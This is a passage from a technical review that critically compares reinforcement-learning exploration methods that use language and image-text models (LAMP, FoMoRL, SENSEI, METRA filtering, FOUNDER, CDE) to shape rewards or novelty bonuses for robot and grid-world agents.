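2. It picks a template such as "Pick up the [NOUN]" and fills in a synonym for one of the objects. The templates and synonyms came from ChatGPT. Some give an order and others describe a finished action, and some mention a robot while others mention a hand.
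3. The policy receives the sentence as a vector, along with the camera images, and acts for one episode.
4. R3M, the progress model from the earlier score curves, scores each frame in place of the plain cosine similarity.
5. The program mixes the score with a novelty bonus and trains the agent on the result:

reward = 0.9 × novelty bonus + 0.1 × language score

The novelty bonus comes from Plan2Explore, an earlier exploration method. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from its actions. Ten further networks each predict the world model's next internal state, and the bonus is how much their predictions differ. The predictions differ more in unfamiliar situations than in ones the agent has met often, so the bonus leads the agent to try things it cannot yet predict.

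The novelty bonus has a weight of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the language score. The language score's influence also depends on the sizes of the two rewards. That influence probably grows during pretraining, because the novelty bonus shrinks as the predictions improve and the language score does not.

Changing the sentence every episode limits the effect of any one wrong score. An agent given a single sentence can settle into a pose that R3M scores too highly for that sentence, but the pose may no longer score well when the sentence changes.

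Adeniji and colleagues choose a sentence that roughly describes the new task and fine-tune the agent on that task's reward. The sentence stays fixed as an input to the policy, so it determines which pretrained behaviour the agent starts from, but the agent is no longer rewarded for matching it.

### Results after fine-tuning

On every task shown, LAMP learned faster than an agent trained from scratch, and it matched or beat Plan2Explore pretraining. The tasks included picking up a cup, pushing a button and taking the lid off a saucepan. Plan2Explore alone also beat training from scratch on most tasks, so part of LAMP's advantage over training from scratch doesn't depend on language. The learning curves cover three seeds, too few to establish the smaller gaps between LAMP and Plan2Explore.

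Adeniji and colleagues cite sparse rewards as motivation for LAMP, but they fine-tuned the agent on a shaped reward computed from the simulator's state. Their results therefore don't show whether LAMP would help an agent reach a first success without a shaped reward.

The agent trained from scratch also had no equivalent of the 100,000 pretraining steps. Those steps took 20 to 24 hours of computing, somewhat longer than fine-tuning. Spending that time makes sense if one pretrained agent is used for many tasks. Plan2Explore is the fairer baseline because it also gets a pretraining phase.

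When Adeniji and colleagues varied the weighting between the novelty reward and the language score, giving novelty more weight generally worked better. The two rewards gave roughly similar results when used alone, and a mixture did best. This suggests that they complement each other, although neither is clearly more useful.

### Prompts from Shakespeare

To test how much the prompts matter, Adeniji and colleagues pretrained agents on six styles of prompt and fine-tuned them to pick up a cup. One style always used "Pick up the [NOUN]". Four combined relevant or irrelevant verbs with synonyms or random nouns. The last used lines from *Hamlet*, such as "Tush, tush, 'twill not appear."

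Prompts that used relevant verbs with synonyms did best, so Adeniji and colleagues used them in the main experiments. This comparison was run on the cup task, which is also one of the main tasks, so LAMP's result on that task is slightly inflated.

The differences between the five action-based styles were modest. Adeniji and colleagues conclude that LAMP is robust to the choice of prompts, but the styles overlap too much for the comparison to test this. The "irrelevant" verbs include "The [NOUN] is firmly grasped" and "Maneuver the end effector to lift up the [NOUN]", which both describe much of what the cup task requires. Similarly, the random nouns for a bag include "gift bag" and "lunch bag".

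The *Hamlet* prompts are a stronger test. Without Plan2Explore, agents pretrained on them did about as well as agents pretrained on relevant instructions. Because R3M's training favours rising scores, it may reward visible change in the scene regardless of the sentence's meaning. Fu and colleagues found something similar when they scrambled the LIV score and performance fell only slightly.

With Plan2Explore added, the *Hamlet* agents did much worse than the agents with relevant prompts. This result is LAMP's best evidence that the meaning of the sentences affects performance. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that once the novelty bonus provides broad coverage, the language score matters more for directing exploration.

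But it is hard to reconcile with the other ablations. If nine tenths of the weight is on novelty, an agent with a meaningless language score should perform about as well as Plan2Explore alone, which did about as well as the language score alone. Perhaps the language term is larger than its weight suggests. With three seeds on one task, one or two bad runs could also produce much of the gap.

A separate test shows that the sentence does affect the pretrained agent's behavior. For the task of putting a phone on its base, Adeniji and colleagues tried ten sentences before fine-tuning and kept the one that earned the most task reward. This improved the results, and the chosen sentence was different for each of the three seeds. But the selection relied on the shaped reward, and under a sparse reward all ten sentences would earn zero unless one of them already led to success.

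### Novelty in the vectors of an image-text model

The other design is a novelty bonus, which needs no sentence. It does need a way to determine when two scenes count as different, which is difficult in a three-dimensional world. An agent that walks around a chair sees new pixels at every step, so a bonus based on pixels keeps rewarding it for looking at the same chair. People would caption all those views in much the same way, so an encoder trained on captions should give them similar vectors. The vectors should differ more between scenes that people would describe differently.

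*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, by Tam and colleagues at DeepMind, tests this idea with two kinds of bonus. The first, taken from a method called Never Give Up, increases with the distance between a new scene's vector and its nearest neighbours among the vectors stored earlier in the episode. The second adapts random network distillation by training its small network to predict the output of the frozen image-text encoder. The policy never receives the vectors.

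In the City environment, the agent explores a 270-by-270-metre area of streets and parks with no task reward. Tam and colleagues divided the map into 1,024 squares and counted how many the agent visited in an episode of 11,250 steps. All rows except the first use the memory-based bonus.

| What the bonus compares | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| No bonus, random actions | 60 |
| Features the agent learned itself | 83 |
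| Image vectors from an ImageNet classifier | 111 |
| CLIP image vectors | 153 |
| ALM image vectors | 162 |
| CLIP text vectors of exact captions | 225 |
| ALM text vectors of exact captions | 241 |
| True position, as coordinates | 346 |
| True position, as map squares | 539 |

(ALM is a model of the same type as CLIP, trained on a different set of captioned images. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show.)

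The exact captions come from a language oracle, a program that reads the simulator's state and describes what the agent is looking at. The captions don't identify the agent's location, so their advantage doesn't come from revealing its coordinates. CLIP and ALM image vectors, which need no oracle, nearly doubled the coverage of the usual learned features. An agent with access to its own position covered at least twice as much again, so a semantic bonus is a poor substitute for position data when that data is available.

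The Playroom tasks are more relevant to this report than LAMP's because they have a sparse reward of 1 for success. The agent has to lift a named object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a teddy bear or rubber duck in a house of three to five rooms. With the memory-based bonus, language-trained vectors made learning 50 to 70% more efficient on lifting and putting and 18 to 38% more efficient on finding, depending on the model. Image vectors worked about as well as the oracle's captions here.

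Three control experiments help to explain the gain:

- To test whether the meaning of the captions matters, Tam and colleagues trained a network to caption scenes and used its error as the bonus. They then replaced the true captions with shuffled ones. Each shuffled caption appeared about as often as before, but it now belonged to scenes that shared some arbitrary visual feature. Agents with shuffled captions still learned to lift objects, but failed at putting and finding.
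- ImageNet vectors helped with lifting and putting, where a single object matters most, and hurt on the finding task, where the scenes are more cluttered.
- Freezing the features that an earlier agent had learned brought no gain, so language-trained vectors don't help merely because they stay fixed during training.

The comparison with shuffled captions is the strongest evidence in this section that semantic knowledge improves exploration, because shuffling keeps the coarseness of language but removes its meaning. Some of the difference might still come from how hard the two sets of captions are to predict, since the bonus is the prediction error.

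The gains also took some tuning. Tam and colleagues tuned the bonus weight separately for each type of vector. They found it crucial to store pretrained vectors only at every eighth step, while the learned features worked as well or better when stored at every step. Swapping CLIP into an existing novelty bonus without similar tuning may bring less benefit.

### Grid worlds and the visit count

Unlike Playroom and City, MiniGrid doesn't resemble photographs, but *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* still reports large gains there with a method called FoMoRL. Its bonus is the change in the CLIP vector, scaled down by a visit count. The baseline, RIDE, uses the same formula but learns its vectors during training.

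Both methods received raw images. Averaged over nine tasks, FoMoRL's final return was 86% higher than RIDE's. Almost all of that difference comes from three tasks on which RIDE scored 0, including a corridor with a hidden key and a maze with blocked doors. Neither method learned anything on chains of 10 or 12 large rooms. The agent could see only a small area around itself, and it spent its time collecting bonuses for small changes within that view. When the bonus was computed from an image of the whole map, FoMoRL solved both tasks, even though the policy still saw only the small area around the agent.

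A semantic bonus can also prevent an agent from learning the task. On some tasks, a larger bonus weight led the agent to keep seeking variety instead of reaching the goal.

CLIP can produce these gains while recognising little of what MiniGrid images depict. When Gupta and colleagues, who developed FoMoRL, gave it a picture of two blue squares, it scored the caption "two blue squares" at 62% and "three blue squares" at 38%. If these percentages use CLIP's standard scaling, the two cosine similarities differ by only about 0.005. CLIP also doesn't recognise that a square stands for a door. A novelty bonus still works because an opened door only has to look different from a closed one, whereas a similarity bonus for "open the door" would need CLIP to recognise the door.

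RIDE may have failed because it had to learn its vectors from pixels. In *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, Andres and Del Ser (2024) gave it MiniGrid's compact encoding instead, which lists the type, colour and state of the object in each cell. FoMoRL still used images. Andres and Del Ser also removed the visit count from both bonuses to see how much it contributed. The table shows how many millions of steps the agent took to reach the optimal policy when the bonus had access to the whole map. A dash means the agent did not learn the task.

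| Task | RIDE | FoMoRL | RIDE, no visit count | FoMoRL, no visit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small rooms | 0.93 | 0.58 | 3.19 | 14.92 |
| 7 larger rooms | – | 2.80 | – | 11.89 |
| 12 large rooms | – | 4.06 | – | 25.32 |
| Key corridor, smaller | 2.07 | 5.13 | 5.27 | 7.12 |
| Key corridor, larger | 7.92 | 8.15 | 11.95 | – |
| Obstructed maze | 29.02 | 16.53 | 24.76 | 15.54 |

Only some of FoMoRL's early gains held. With the better encoding, RIDE learned the key corridor and the maze, two tasks on which it had scored 0 in 2022, and it beat FoMoRL on the corridors. FoMoRL still had a clear advantage on the larger chains of rooms and in the maze. Andres and Del Ser suggest that the corridors contain a wider variety of objects, which helps RIDE learn useful vectors, while CLIP's vectors stay fixed.

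Much of FoMoRL's speed comes from the visit count, which contains no semantic knowledge. Without the count, FoMoRL needed 26 times as many steps on the small rooms and never learned the larger corridor. In the maze, however, the count made little difference. A further control using a frozen encoder with random weights would show how much of the remaining gain depends on CLIP's training rather than on having any fixed vectors at all.

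### Semantic knowledge without a goal sentence

In the novelty experiments, grouping scenes by how people would describe them made exploration more efficient than grouping them by arbitrary visual features. These groupings indicate which differences between scenes are worth noticing, but not which scenes lead to the goal.

LAMP sets its pretraining reward using sentences about whatever objects are on the table. The sentence describing the real task is later used only as an input to the policy. If LAMP's language score helps, it may be because it gets the arm to handle objects, which is useful preparation for most tabletop tasks. The agent could benefit even if the score were never accurate for a particular instruction.

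A similarity bonus for a specific goal must also favor scenes on the route to that goal over other meaningful scenes. To test whether it does, one group of agents could pretrain on the task's own sentence and another on sentences about other objects in the same scene. Both groups would use the same novelty bonus and then train on the sparse task reward. Neither LAMP nor the novelty studies included this comparison.

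### Pretraining after LAMP

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) kept LAMP's combination of a semantic reward with Plan2Explore but dropped the sentences. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images from earlier exploration and asked which was more interesting, then trained a small network on GPT-4's answers to score how interesting an image is. During pretraining, the agent's reward is this score plus the Plan2Explore bonus, and the weight on the bonus rises once the score passes a threshold. The agent therefore heads for an interesting situation and then tries new actions there.

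Sancaktar and colleagues tested their method on two tasks in the dungeon game MiniHack, each with ten seeds. One task required a key to open a door, and the other required a key to open a chest. During 500,000 steps without task reward, their agents picked up keys and solved both tasks more often than agents that used Plan2Explore alone. The researchers then used the pretrained world models to train new policies on the task reward. These policies learned faster than policies trained from scratch or with Plan2Explore's world model. Plan2Explore pretraining did not consistently beat training from scratch.

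This is a stronger result than LAMP's, with more seeds and sparse task rewards. It supports the claim that adding semantic guidance to novelty-seeking during pretraining can help. But the guidance came from a generative model's judgement of what is interesting, and building the score took another 500,000 steps of Plan2Explore exploration.

When Sancaktar and colleagues removed the novelty bonus, the agent often carried the key to the chest and hovered there. Hovering earned a high score and opening the chest ended the episode, as in the example of the arm beside the door. Hovering may be the best policy, but that matters less in pretraining. The agent only has to open the chest often enough for the world model to learn what happens, and the novelty bonus was enough for that.

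CLIP scores have had narrower success as a filter on another exploration reward. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) starts from METRA, which rewards an agent for learning to travel in many different directions. On a simulated two-legged cheetah, METRA alone learned skills that flipped the robot over in more than 70% of episodes. Yang and colleagues kept METRA's reward when the image's CLIP score was higher for a sentence about the robot standing normally than for one about it flipping over, and set the reward to zero otherwise. The robot then rarely flipped and covered about as much ground as before.

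Using the raw similarities as the multiplier worked poorly. The formula explains why:

weight = exp(c₁) / (exp(c₁) + exp(c₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the image's cosine similarities to the wanted and unwanted sentences. If they are 0.26 and 0.24, the weight is 0.505, and swapping them gives 0.495, so the reward hardly changes when the robot flips. Agents trained on this score alone learned only static postures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise, but the tiny differences in score between good and bad scenes are probably a large part of the reason.

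Yang and colleagues also reversed the filter's output at random. The robot flipped over more often as this noise increased, but even when the filter was no better than chance, the area covered fell only from 29 to 26.7. CLIP therefore influenced how the robot moved much more than how widely it explored. The filter can also be too strict. A four-legged robot stayed near its starting point when it received no reward for unwanted poses, but explored much more when those poses received a tenth of the usual reward.

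The evidence on later tasks is mixed. Across three seeds, a controller that chose among the cheetah's frozen skills learned to reach target positions faster with the filtered skills than with METRA's. In a simulated kitchen, different sentences led the robot arm to different areas, but Yang and colleagues found no way to use those skills to solve the kitchen tasks better.

Similarity is less reliable when it has to define the behaviour by itself. In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded data and translated each text or video prompt into a goal state inside it. Rewarding cosine similarity to that state gave an average score of 0.52 across their tasks, while rewarding a short predicted time to reach it gave 0.81. The gap came from movement tasks. On making the cheetah run, cosine similarity scored 0.21 and predicted time scored 0.81, probably because an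 agent can match a runner's pose without running. On five kitchen tasks, which end in a fixed scene, cosine similarity did slightly better on average. The experiment concerns the form of the reward more than exploration, because the cosine compares two states of the world model and the data came from a fixed dataset.

*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the task description to guide exploration. A vision-language model uses the description to pick out the relevant objects in the image, the policy learns to reconstruct that information, and the accuracy of the reconstruction determines the exploration bonus. The bonus does not depend on how closely the scene matches a description of success. The method explored efficiently on five simulated manipulation tasks, even when the vision-language model's output contained errors, and a real robot arm reached 80% success on one task.
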